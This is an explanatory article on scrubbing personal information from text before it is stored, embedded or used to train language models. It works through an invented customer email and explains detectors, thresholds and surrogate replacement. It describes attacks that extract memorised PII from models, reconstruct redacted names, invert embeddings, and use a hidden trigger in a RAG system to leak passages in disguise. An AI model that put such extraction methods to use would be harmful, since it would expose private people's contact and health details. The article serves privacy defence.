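# Scrubbing sensitive text before storage to prevent leakage from language models

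## What leaks from language models and what scrubbing is meant to stop

Scrubbing, or sanitising, means finding the sensitive details in a text and deleting or replacing them before anyone stores the text or trains a language model on it. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers train these models on web pages, emails, support tickets and medical notes, and many businesses also connect them to a searchable collection of internal documents. All of these sources contain information about people. According to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), web training sets alone contain millions of instances of personal information, and developers have largely neglected to filter it out.

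Private text can leak in two ways. Training may have stored it in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or the system may fetch it from a datastore, a separate collection of text that the model searches while it answers.

### One email and what it gives away

Take an invented email to a shop:

> Hello, this is Marta Lindqvist in Hexham. Could you ring me on 01632 960417 about my refund? I have Crohn's disease and can't get to the shop this week.

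Personal information, or personally identifiable information (PII), identifies a person, alone or in combination with other information. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) divides it into direct identifiers, such as a passport number, which identify someone on their own, and indirect identifiers, such as a date or place of birth, which do so only in combination. Marta's phone number is a direct identifier, and her full name is usually treated as one too, even though other people may share it.

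The town is an indirect identifier. Thousands of people live in Hexham, but far fewer of them have Crohn's disease, and fewer still are waiting for a refund from this shop. The illness is what Marta would least like strangers to know, and it also helps them find her. Such combinations can be very revealing. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population. Privacy laws have their own definitions of personal data.

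A span is a continuous stretch of text that a scrubber marks for removal. "Marta Lindqvist" and "01632 960417" are both spans. A scrubber that caught all four sensitive spans would leave "this is [NAME] in [TOWN]", a request to ring [PHONE] about a refund, and a mention of [ILLNESS], so the shop could still see what kind of request it was. If it looked only for names and phone numbers, "Hexham" and "Crohn's disease" would stay in the text.

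### How the email ends up in the weights

Suppose the shop wants a model that drafts replies, and fine-tunes one on its old correspondence, which means taking a finished model and training it further on a smaller set of texts. Training works through each email token by token and nudges the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Researchers score the result with perplexity. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, it is

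perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that is certain of every token has a perplexity of 1. On text the model has never seen, low perplexity is a sign of a useful model. On the training text itself there is a cheap way to get it, and Lukas and colleagues point out that the "optimal" solution to the training objective would be to memorise every record.

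Models store only parts of their training text, and it matters which parts. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, describe fine-tuning as learning first what many examples share and only later what is peculiar to each. In one experiment, they invented files on job applicants and gave each applicant a portal number, computed from details in the file by a rule that the text never states. When the rule was easy, the model learned it and memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model could reduce its error only by tying each number to the applicant's name. Marta's phone number is like the hard cases, because nothing else in her email predicts it.

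The same experiments found more memorisation with longer training, smaller datasets and higher learning rates (the size of each change to the weights). Stopping training once predictions on held-out text stopped improving removed much of it, but helped least with rare, hard-to-predict spans, which would include phone numbers. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) also lists duplicated text, larger models and longer prompts as causes. The effect of duplication is less settled. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on German hospital records and found that the number of times an identifier appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could recover it.

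Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce specific pieces of its training text. Extraction means recovering that text by querying the model, and it can fail even when the model has memorised the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) stresses that a failed extraction does not show that a text was absent from the training data, since a different procedure might have succeeded. This dependence on procedure also makes overall memorisation rates hard to estimate. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates of between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, each an average for particular models, datasets and procedures.

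### From GPT-2 to recent models

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) described ways to test neural networks for unintended memorisation. According to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), Carlini and other colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 2021 using only ordinary queries.

Newer models still leak personal data. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (October 2026), Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues asked Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, and instructed it not to search the internet. The model returned a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%. However, a consistent answer may still be wrong, and a famous person's birthday is usually public.

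Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They gave models the 200 tokens that came before an email address, phone number or Twitter handle in a web passage, and counted a hit only if the output matched the original exactly. Versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 produced hits, in some cases even after the researchers had translated the passage into another language. Meta and Alibaba have not confirmed that these passages were in their training data, but the exact matches suggest that at least some were.

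How much Marta should worry depends a good deal on who is prompting the model and what they already have. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared two ways of prompting three models whose training data is public, the largest being OLMo 3 32B. Prompts copied from the openings of training documents produced between 4 and 57 times as much near-verbatim training text as ordinary sentences did. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much as they did with the copied openings, but most of it was licences, code and templates. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) reports true-positive rates below 1% when models were asked for email addresses and phone numbers without any hint about a particular person.

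These results suggest that chatbots are unlikely to reveal strangers' phone numbers at random, but they are less reassuring about a patient attacker. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2025) found that repeated and varied queries could raise extraction rates up to fivefold over single queries, and that fine-tuned models leaked more than models without fine-tuning.

### How the email comes back from a datastore

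Now suppose that instead of training a model, the shop puts its emails in a datastore. Software splits them into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a customer types a question, the software embeds it too, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and pastes them into the model's prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

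A few weeks later, another customer asks whether the shop gives refunds to people who can't come in. Marta's email closely matches the question, so the system retrieves it and puts her name, number, town and illness into the model's prompt, word for word. A single stored mention is enough for this to happen, because the factors that govern memorisation don't affect retrieval.

A case in *RAGLeak* (2026) shows how much surplus detail can travel this way. The datastore held emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company whose correspondence became public. The email that the system retrieved for one question also contained several email addresses, a physical address, and telephone, fax and mobile numbers, none of which the question called for. (The attack in that paper uses a hidden trigger to make the model pass on such passages in disguised form.)

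A chatbot with web search uses the whole web as its datastore. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, describes a reporter's test of several chatbots in May 2026. ChatGPT supplied an old but genuine phone number and home address, apparently from a PDF of a 2016 public-records request. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini declined to give the number. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in these systems, notes that a badly secured datastore can also leak without a model, because anyone who gets in can read its contents.

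### What an attacker already knows

Lukas and colleagues sort attacks on a model's weights by the attacker's starting knowledge, and later experiments largely follow their scheme.

In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training data. The attacker has the model generate a lot of text and collects everything that looks like a name or a phone number. The more of the training set's PII this collection includes, the more successful the attack. Some of the collected items will be invented, since a model can easily produce a well-formed address that belongs to nobody. To separate real PII from invented PII, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) checked outputs against a list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers known to be in the training text.

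The word "extraction" causes some confusion because many papers, including those by Nazare and colleagues and Szep and colleagues, also use it for attacks that feed the model the exact words that came before the secret. An attacker who has those words knows far more than the one Lukas and colleagues assume, so the resulting rates aren't directly comparable.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker has a redacted passage, such as an email containing "this is [NAME] in Hexham", and tries to recover the name. In Lukas and colleagues' version, the target model generates candidate names, the attacker puts each one into the gap, and then picks the one that gives the whole passage the lowest perplexity. This works only if the model was trained on an unredacted copy, which could happen when a hospital publishes redacted notes but trains on the originals, or when a scrubber misses the name in a second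 email.

Furukawa and Oprea refine the ranking step. A common birth date or a large city scores well for any target, so they also measure how probable each candidate is after a neutral phrase such as "The date of birth is". They then favour candidates that the target's own details make more likely. On models fine-tuned with medical and legal conversations, even limited knowledge of a person's circumstances could substantially improve the attack.

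In an inference attack, the attacker has the redacted passage and also a list of candidates, perhaps the names of the shop's dozen customers in Hexham. Choosing from the list is much easier than guessing without one. A related attack, membership inference, tests only whether a given record was in the training data. That alone is damaging if the data came from a Crohn's clinic, because it shows that the person was probably a patient there.

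All these measurements need a baseline, because a model may get a name right by luck or from public sources. Lukas and colleagues therefore discard any detail that the model could produce before fine-tuning. In tests by Szep and colleagues, the smallest Llama model was given the 50 tokens before each patient's name. It reproduced one name exactly after fine-tuning, and it also reproduced one without fine-tuning. When they also supplied the name's first letter, correct answers rose from 25 to 91, but the number of different names stayed at 15.

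### Where scrubbing sits, and why the timing matters

Scrubbing belongs after collection and before training, embedding or logging, since each of these makes a lasting copy. Logs are easy to forget, but a company may later fine-tune a model on its stored conversations, including any sensitive text left in them. If Marta writes again and the shop needs her name to find her earlier email, it can instead protect the passage after retrieval, before it reaches the model, as *SoK* suggests. The unscrubbed original then stays in the store.

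Mistakes in a datastore are fairly easy to repair. The shop deletes Marta's email and its embedding, and the next search can't find them. The model's weights have no separate entry for the email that the shop could delete. Retraining without the email would be expensive, and Ha and colleagues list the weaknesses of the cheaper options. "Unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a text, often damage other knowledge, and attackers can undo them by rephrasing the question or training the model further. Output filters can also miss leaks. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* describes one that blocked every verbatim repetition of training text but still let the information through when the prompt asked for a slightly different style.

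Ha and colleagues repair the leak, in a way that held up in their tests, by fine-tuning the model on about ten invented samples that tie the person to a false value, which displaces the true one. But the method works one person at a time, on request, and they built it for birthdays, email addresses and home addresses. Marta would first have to discover that the model had her details. Scrubbing them before training would avoid this, provided the scrubber found them. Lukas and colleagues conclude that in practice scrubbing reduces leakage but doesn't prevent it, partly because detectors miss some sensitive text.

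### Scoring a detector

The detector is the program or model that marks the sensitive spans. Recall is the share of truly sensitive spans that it finds, and precision is the share of the spans it marks that are truly sensitive. Suppose a batch of emails contains 20 sensitive spans, and a detector marks 18 spans, of which 15 are sensitive. Its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its precision is 15/18, or about 83%. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score:

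F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here comes to about 79%.

Recall matters most for preventing leakage. The five missed spans are stored unchanged, and any of them could be Marta's phone number. The three false alarms remove only harmless words from the shop's text, perhaps a product name that looked like a surname. F1 treats the two kinds of error alike, so a detector with 83% recall and 75% precision would get the same score while leaving fewer sensitive spans in the text.

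## How sensitive spans are found and replaced

Most scrubbers run one or more detectors in a short loop. Lukas and colleagues use a very simple one that goes through the dataset sentence by sentence and puts [MASK] in place of everything the detector flags as personal information. More complete systems also give each candidate span a confidence score, resolve conflicts between overlapping candidates, and end with a human check.

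```
for each document:
    for each passage in split(document):
        candidates = []
        for each detector:
            add detector(passage) to candidates   # start, end, type, score
        discard candidates with score < threshold
        spans = resolve_overlaps(candidates)
        for each span in spans, last one first:
            replace the text from start to end
read a random sample by hand
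if the sample is good enough, store the documents
```

The loop starts by splitting the text, because many detectors accept only a limited amount at once. In *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, Ji, Shen and colleagues worked with student texts of up to 17,405 characters, while Microsoft's Azure detection service took at most 5,120 in its immediate mode. A careless cut can separate "Marta" from "Lindqvist", or a phone number from the words that show what it is, so cutting between sentences or letting neighbouring passages overlap is safer.

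Detectors often differ on where a span begins and ends, or on what type it is. The guide to *Presidio Anonymizer*, part of Microsoft's open-source scrubbing toolkit Presidio, gives rules for handling these conflicts. If two detectors mark the same characters as different types, the software uses the type with the higher confidence score. If one span lies inside another, it uses the longer one, even if that one has a lower score. If two spans overlap only partly, it replaces both, so "I'm George Washington Square Park" can become `I'm <PERSON><LOCATION>`.

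The software has to apply the score threshold before the overlap rules, because those rules can choose a long span over a short one with a higher score. Suppose one detector marks "Marta" with a score of 0.9, another marks "Marta Lindqvist" with 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. If the software resolves the overlap first, it keeps the longer span, then discards it for scoring below the threshold, and the whole name stays in the email. If it applies the threshold first, the email reads "[NAME] Lindqvist", so only the surname leaks.

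Replacement runs from the end of the passage to the start, which keeps the recorded positions of the remaining spans correct. If a program worked forwards, replacing the 15 characters of "Marta Lindqvist" with the 6 of [NAME] would move everything after it nine places to the left, and the program would then cut a later phone number in the wrong place. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) uses this end-to-start order in a system that cleans instructions and screenshots before they go to a remote model.

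Checking a sample by hand gives less assurance than it seems to. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen emails and finds no missed spans, 1% of all the emails could still contain one, because at that rate about one in twenty such samples would have no misses. In a store of 100,000 emails, 1,000 would then still contain sensitive text.

### What each kind of detector can see

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. One for British phone numbers might match a zero, four digits, a space and six more digits. It would find "01632 960417" but miss the same number if someone grouped the digits differently. Regular expressions suit anything with a fixed format, such as email addresses and bank account numbers, but are little use for names.

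Some numbers contain a check of their own. Card issuers choose the last digit of a card number so that the whole number passes the Luhn check. Starting from the right, double every second digit, subtract 9 from any result above 9, and add everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. Here is the calculation for 4012 8888 8888 1881, a number that payment companies publish for testing:

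```
card number       4 0 1 2   8 8 8 8   8 8 8 8   1 8 8 1
after doubling    8 0 2 2   7 8 7 8   7 8 7 8   2 8 7 1
sum               12      + 30      + 30      + 18      = 90
```

The number passes the check. Only about one in ten random 16-digit strings would, so the check rejects most order numbers and tracking codes that look like card numbers. It also rejects a real card number with one mistyped digit. PDF Tools, which makes document software, lets users choose how to handle a failed match. Strict mode discards the match, while relaxed mode keeps it but lowers its score by 0.30. If Marta mistyped one digit of her card number, strict mode would leave the number in the email with the other fifteen digits correct.

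Weak patterns can't reliably identify sensitive text without context. Microsoft gives the example of a driver's licence number, which could be any nine digits. Presidio can raise the score of such a match when a related word, such as "licence", appears nearby. By default it compares only single words, so a phrase like "ring me on" would not raise the score.

Word lists can cover names, towns and hospitals. They work best when an organisation already knows who its text is about. For example, the shop can search for Marta because she is in its customer records. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a similar approach at Stanford's hospital system, where a scrubber searches for known names from a database, alongside patterns and language software, and staff then review the results by hand. But a list doesn't distinguish the customer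 Hope from the noun "hope", and it won't include the sister Marta mentions in passing.

Named-entity recognition (NER) also takes account of the surrounding sentence. A model trained on hand-labelled text gives every token a label: B for the beginning of a span, I for the inside of one, and O for anything outside. On Marta's email, the correct labels would be:

```
Hello   ,   this   is   Marta    Lindqvist   in   Hexham   .
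O       O   O      O    B-NAME   I-NAME      O    B-TOWN   O

ring   me   on   01632     960417    about   my   refund
O      O    O    B-PHONE   I-PHONE   O       O    O
```

The B label marks the first token of a name, so it separates adjacent names. In "Marta Lindqvist Tom Reed", a B-NAME label on "Tom" shows that a second name starts there. An NER model can recognise a surname it has never seen by using context, such as the words "this is", which often come before a name. But it can also find "Marta" and miss "Lindqvist", because it labels each token separately and "Lindqvist" is rare in English text.

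Named entity recognition (NER) models find only the types of detail that their training labels cover, so a model without a label for illnesses would miss a mention of someone's illness. Lukas and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no publicly available NER model marked complex details such as a description of someone's appearance. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) describes software that handles 27 categories of detail in medical notes, but a person still has to remove phrases such as "governor's wife".

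Some tools run several of these methods over the same text. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* uses a set of recognisers, some based on patterns and some on NER models, and returns the type, position and confidence score of each match. Microsoft warns that the tool may miss some sensitive text and advises users to add other protections.

Adding detectors helps only to the extent that they catch spans the others miss. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (Bao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial scrubber with a panel of eleven other detectors. On the original documents, the panel found on average 75.9% of the sensitive spans that the scrubber had replaced, but only 59.3% of those it had left in place. The gap suggests that spans that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for others, although some of the leftover spans were of kinds the scrubber wasn't built to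 remove.

A prompted language model is the easiest detector to extend to details with no fixed form, because its instructions can be written in plain words, such as "mark everything that could identify the customer, including health conditions". Ji and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to return the text with markers around each sensitive detail. Bao and colleagues searched the original text for the strings their models returned to recover their positions. That search can fail if the model corrects the spelling of a name while copying it. Running the model on another company's servers also reduces privacy, because that company receives the unscrubbed text.

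Prompted models often mark text that isn't sensitive. Ji and colleagues illustrate the harm with "the Newton method", which a scrubber could turn into "the David method". They tested a second model, the verifier, which checks each marked span in context and rejects false alarms.

Source code needs its own patterns for detecting secrets such as passwords and API keys (strings that let a program use an online service). Many keys begin with fixed letters, and long random strings stand out from ordinary words. A password like "hexham1987" has neither feature, so the best clue is often the variable name in front of it, such as `db_password`. A general tool may not look for passwords or keys at all. For example, CodeRabbit, a code-review service, can run Presidio over changed files, but its list of supported types covers only contact, bank, card, tax and cryptocurrency details.

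### Moving the threshold

Suppose a batch of emails contains 10 sensitive spans. A detector proposes 14 candidates, of which 9 are sensitive, and it overlooks the tenth sensitive span, a nickname, entirely. The shop could then choose among these settings:

| Threshold | Spans marked | Truly sensitive | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 7 | 70% | 78% |
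| 0 | 14 | 9 | 90% | 64% |

Lowering the threshold finds more sensitive spans but also damages more harmless text. It can't raise recall above 90% here, because the threshold only filters candidates and the nickname was never a candidate.

Products built on Presidio have very different default thresholds. Microsoft uses 0, which keeps every candidate. NVIDIA uses 0.2 in its software for filtering chatbot inputs and outputs, deepset uses 0.35 in its document-search software, and Equalify, a university tool for course materials, uses 0.85. Equalify also switches off recognition of names, places and dates, because Presidio often mistook technical terms, company names and job titles for them. That is reasonable for lecture notes, but it would leave every customer's name and town in the shop's emails.

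Each recogniser in Presidio sets its own confidence scores, as Microsoft explains, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the match is right half the time. The shop would have to label some of its own emails to find out how a given threshold affects detection.

With several detectors, the number that must agree works like another threshold. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, tested this on the Enron emails. Requiring a mark from only one of 13 detectors left 152 names in clear text, while requiring two to agree left 1,816. But the one-detector rule also marked more than a third of the tokens that identified nobody.

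### What to put in the gap

After a phone call, the shop might write this note: "Marta Lindqvist in Hexham rang about a refund. Marta wants a call back on 01632 960417." Suppose the detector finds every sensitive span except the second "Marta".

| Replacement | The note afterwards | What a model can still learn | How the missed "Marta" looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | in rang about a refund. Marta wants a call back on. | The topic, in broken grammar | The only name left, so probably real |
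| Generic mask | [MASK] in [MASK] rang about a refund. Marta wants a call back on [MASK]. | The topic, and where details stood | Obviously real |
| Type label | [NAME] in [TOWN] rang about a refund. Marta wants a call back on [PHONE]. | That callers give a name, a town and a number | Obviously real |
| Consistent pseudonym | PERSON_17 in TOWN_4 rang about a refund. Marta wants a call back on PHONE_9. | Also which notes concern the same customer | Obviously real, and a clue to who PERSON_17 is |
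| Surrogate | Helen Marsh in Ludlow rang about a refund. Marta wants a call back on 01632 960882. | Natural sentences with false details | Like another invented name, or a second person |
| Generalisation | A customer in a town in Northumberland rang about a refund. Marta wants a call back on a landline. | The rough location | Oddly exact, so probably real |
| Dropping the document | (nothing) | Nothing | Gone with the rest |

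Replacing sensitive spans with type labels may be enough for a model that drafts replies. The model can learn to write "Dear [NAME]", and other software can fill in the name later. A generic mask reveals slightly less, but it also removes the information about whether the original text named a person or a town.

A consistent pseudonym lets both the model and an attacker follow one customer through several messages. Lukas and colleagues point out that facts gathered from many sentences about one pseudonym make the person easier to identify. If the scrubber misses a name and a single note connects "Marta" with PERSON_17, a reader can attach her name to every other note about PERSON_17.

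Some scrubbers compute the pseudonym with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length code that is hard to reverse. Hashing alone protects phone numbers poorly, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. Maier and colleagues add a secret key to the calculation, which blocks this attack as long as the key stays secret.

Replacing details consistently is also difficult. The software of Maier and colleagues treated "Dr. Weber" and "weber" as one person but "Weber" and "Kay Weber" as two, so unrelated people named Weber could share a replacement, and the same person could have several. On the Enron emails, replacements for the same person changed between documents at a rate of 37.7%. Enforcing consistency more strictly would have lowered that rate but given more unrelated people the same replacement. Yuan and Li had the same trouble with addresses,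 which may appear in full on one screen and as "5th Ave." on the next. They stored the parts of each address separately and kept similar records for other details, which raised a score for keeping such variants together from 0.04 with exact matching to 0.81.

Surrogates keep the text natural, but their source matters. In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tried several replacements for details in a datastore: an end-of-document marker, a fixed dummy such as "123-456-789" for every phone number, and a random phone number from the public web. A number from the web may belong to a stranger, whose contact details then appear in text about somebody else.

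Generalisation keeps some of the meaning that the other methods lose, but "a town in Northumberland" is still an indirect identifier. (Some systems go further and rewrite the whole passage until a second model can no longer guess whom it describes.)

Dropping the whole document is crude, but unlike all the other methods, it removes all of Marta's details even if the detector finds only one. But nearly every customer signs their emails, so the shop would have little left to train on.

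### Hiding in plain sight

Detectors miss some identifiers, so some researchers who share medical notes replace the ones they find with realistic surrogates, which make the missed ones harder to spot. They call this hiding in plain sight. A project description on KP Researcher Profiles gives the example of "Mr. Jones, a 64 yo male with his son Doug". Jones and the age are invented, and Doug is a real name that the detector missed, but a reader can't tell this from the sentence. With labels instead of surrogates, the sentence would read "[NAME], a [AGE] yo male with his son Doug", which would reveal Doug as a real name.

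The idea works fairly well against human readers. Ji and colleagues report a test in which expert readers searched scrubbed medical notes for real details that had slipped through. The readers found 26.8% of these details on average, and 62.8% of the details they took for real were invented.

Surrogates hide missed details less well from software than from human readers. In a "parrot attack", the attacker labels the spans that look sensitive in part of the released text, trains a new detector on that part, and runs it on the rest. Because the surrogates are where the original detector succeeded, the new detector learns to find the same kinds of span and tends to miss the same kinds. Any name it misses may therefore be real. Osborne and colleagues cite evidence that a machine-learning attack could expose two-thirds of the details the original detector missed.

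Poor surrogates make the attacker's work easier. Many scrubbers draw them from Faker, a free library of invented names and addresses. According to *SurrogateShield* (2026), Faker favours common Western names and American address formats, which can look out of place in messages from people elsewhere. Bao and colleagues found that detectors often caught more of Faker's values than of the real ones. Presidio, for example, found 78.9% of Faker's values and 75.9% of the originals. The difference is small, but a trained detector can use this kind of regularity.

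Consistent surrogates have another weakness. In an example from Osborne and colleagues, the surrogate for a patient called Sandy is always Sara, so a single missed "Sandy" is recognizable as her real name. If each mention gets a new random name instead, one missed "Sandy" looks like another surrogate, but two stand out because surrogates rarely repeat. Their method randomly keeps the last surrogate or draws a new one at each mention. One run produced Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria. Because Maria appears three times, up to three missed mentions of "Sandy" could also pass for surrogates.

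They tested this in simulations on hospital notes that contained a median of 224 direct identifiers each. If a detector misses each of them independently with probability m, the chance that a note with k of them keeps at least one is

1 − (1 − m)^k

With a miss rate of m = 0.1% and k = 224, this is already about 20%. Across all the notes, which varied a lot in length, 27.1% leaked at that miss rate with consistent surrogates and 0.1% leaked with the coin-toss method. At a miss rate of 5%, 94.2% and 57.7% leaked. The simulation counts a note as leaked only when the real value appears more often than any surrogate, so it assumes an attacker who looks only at frequency, while a parrot attack uses other clues. The coin-toss method also gives the patient different names within a note, which can confuse software that has to work out who is who.

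Maier and colleagues tried two other attacks on surrogates. The first compared how often each surrogate appeared with how common real names are, and the only names it got right were ones that the detector had missed. The second asked a language model to pick the removed name from a list of ten. On public court judgments, the model was right 34% of the time with type labels but only 11% of the time with surrogates, which is close to guessing. Maier and colleagues suggest that the model remembered the judgments from its training and that the false names misled it. However, an attacker who knows about the surrogates can replace each one with [PERSON] to recover the labelled version.

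Hiding in plain sight was designed for people reading released notes, and it protects less when the leak comes from a language model. The missed phone number is still in the training text, so the model can memorise it, and an attacker who extracts twenty numbers, nineteen of them invented, can ring them all. Surrogates also make it harder for the shop to check for misses. In tests by Bao and colleagues, detectors found the scrubber's surrogates almost as often as the values they had replaced (74.7% against 75.9%), so running a detector again on the finished text would mostly flag surrogates. It is better to look for misses while the text still has labels and put the surrogates in afterwards.

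### Why scrubbing comes before embedding

Attackers can partly turn embeddings back into text, so a datastore that keeps only the embeddings and discards the passages can still leak sensitive content. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) formalizes the problem. An encoder φ turns a text x into an embedding e = φ(x), and an attacker who has only e tries to find a text x̂ approximately equal to x.

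The best-known method, vec2text (2023), repeatedly corrects a guess at the original text. One model makes the first guess from the stolen embedding. The attacker embeds that guess with the same encoder, then gives a second model the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them. The second model writes a better guess, and the cycle repeats until the embeddings stop getting closer. The attacker only needs to be able to use the encoder, not see its inner workings, and anyone can buy access to a commercial encoder.

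Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, ran this attack on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitals and spacing. The original vec2text work recovered 92% of texts of 32 tokens in its best setting. These texts are short, and the health questions often followed stock forms such as "What are the symptoms of", which are easier to guess than a phone number. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers. Still, a sentence like "I have Crohn's disease" is short and ordinary enough to be at risk.

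Scrubbing text before embedding it is safer than adding random noise to the stored embeddings, because the embedding then never contains the sensitive details. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack designed for noisy embeddings. If the shop embeds Marta's email and scrubs only the stored text, her illness may still be recoverable from the embedding. The shop would have to delete that embedding and compute a new one from the scrubbed text.

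The order matters even more in the datastores that Huang and colleagues studied, where each entry pairs a word in the text with an embedding of the words before it. Replacing "Hexham" only in its own entry would leave it in the embeddings for the words that follow.

Scrubbing text before storage protects only what the detector finds. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* warns that the larger a collection of medical notes grows, the more certain it is that some names will slip through. It shows that word embeddings computed from such notes can expose those names too.

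## What scrubbing can and cannot guarantee in principle

Even a detector that found everything on its list would miss any private information the list left out. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) argues that nobody can write a complete list, because whether a passage is private depends on who says it to whom. Marta had good reason to tell the shop about her Crohn's disease, but a chatbot that repeated the same sentence to her employer would violate her privacy.

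### Why no list is complete

The argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum. The theory describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. A scrubber has only the text, which often doesn't show who was meant to read it or what they had promised.

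In the main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of her children and later tells Charlie the news. If a scrubber deletes Alice's messages, Bob's messages still reveal her divorce. If it deletes the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, the message to Charlie remains. That message might say only "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?", which contains no name, number or address.

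Scrubbing can also miss details with a fixed format, since people write email addresses as "first initial last name at gmail dot com" and spell out numbers. Sensitivity changes over time, too. For over a year, more than 300 journalists discussed in confidence the Panama Papers, leaked documents about shell companies. Their findings then became public, but their sources' names had to stay secret. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people explicitly meant for the public.

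How much this argument weakens the case for scrubbing depends on what the scrubber's owner has promised. The shop can't guarantee that its model will never reveal anything private about a customer, because it can't specify what it has to remove. Alice's divorce is no objection, however, if the shop promises only to make leaks of customers' phone numbers rarer. It can define a phone number, estimate how many its scrubber misses, and attack its own model to see how many leak. Brown and colleagues call sanitising useful for well-defined details whose sensitivity doesn't depend on context, and say that it can reduce risk by some unknown amount.

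Part of the argument is also out of date. The 2022 paper said that current algorithms couldn't recognise the custody question as sensitive, but a developer can now ask a language model to mark anything that hints at a divorce. Still, no detector can use a fact that isn't in the text. Whether Bob was free to tell Charlie depends on what Alice had asked of him, which even a human reader couldn't learn from the messages.

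Their remedy of training on public text doesn't help the shop much, because that text won't teach a model how the shop handles refunds. They also suggest fine-tuning a publicly trained model on one person's private text for that person's use alone, but that doesn't suit the shop, whose model has to answer everybody.

In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to the prompts people send to chatbots rather than to training data. They reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts. More than three-quarters proposed a method meant for every kind of use, and more than half didn't discuss its limits. They argue that no single method can combine strong guarantees, good answers, low cost, adaptability and ease of use. They rate sanitising as fast and easy but without guarantees. It would suit someone polishing casual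 emails in a second language, but not an employee working with confidential company documents.

The two papers differ on whether weak protection is better than none. Brown and colleagues say that any such technique can only benefit the individual user. Ganesh, More and colleagues reply that an imperfect tool may make people complacent and lead them to share more than they otherwise would. Both can be right, because the first claim is about a given text and the second is about how much people choose to write.

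### The arithmetic of misses

Once the shop can define a kind of detail, the next limit is the detector's recall. Lukas and colleagues cite 97% for names in clinical notes. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) lists published results for clinical text ranging from 86% to 99.6%. In a collection with a million sensitive spans, 97% recall leaves 30,000 in place, and 99.6% leaves 4,000.

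These totals don't show how many people are affected. Suppose the million spans are the names of 100,000 people, each mentioned ten times. If the detector misses each mention independently with probability 3%, the formula used earlier for hospital notes gives the chance that a given person keeps at least one mention:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

so about 26,000 people remain named somewhere. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) uses a stricter measure of recall for this reason, and counts a person's name as masked only if the detector masks every mention of it. By that measure, recall here would be 74%.

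Real misses aren't independent, because some names are harder to recognise than others. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or syndrome. They asked 12 language models to find these names in short sentences that could describe either a person or a thing. Recall was 20–40% lower than for popular American first names. For example, when a sentence mentioned "traces of Adomite" at a work site, popular models took the surname for a substance, probably because adamite is a mineral. The researchers chose deliberately confusing names and sentences, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary emails. But if a customer called Adomite signs every message in the same way, the name is equally hard to detect each time.

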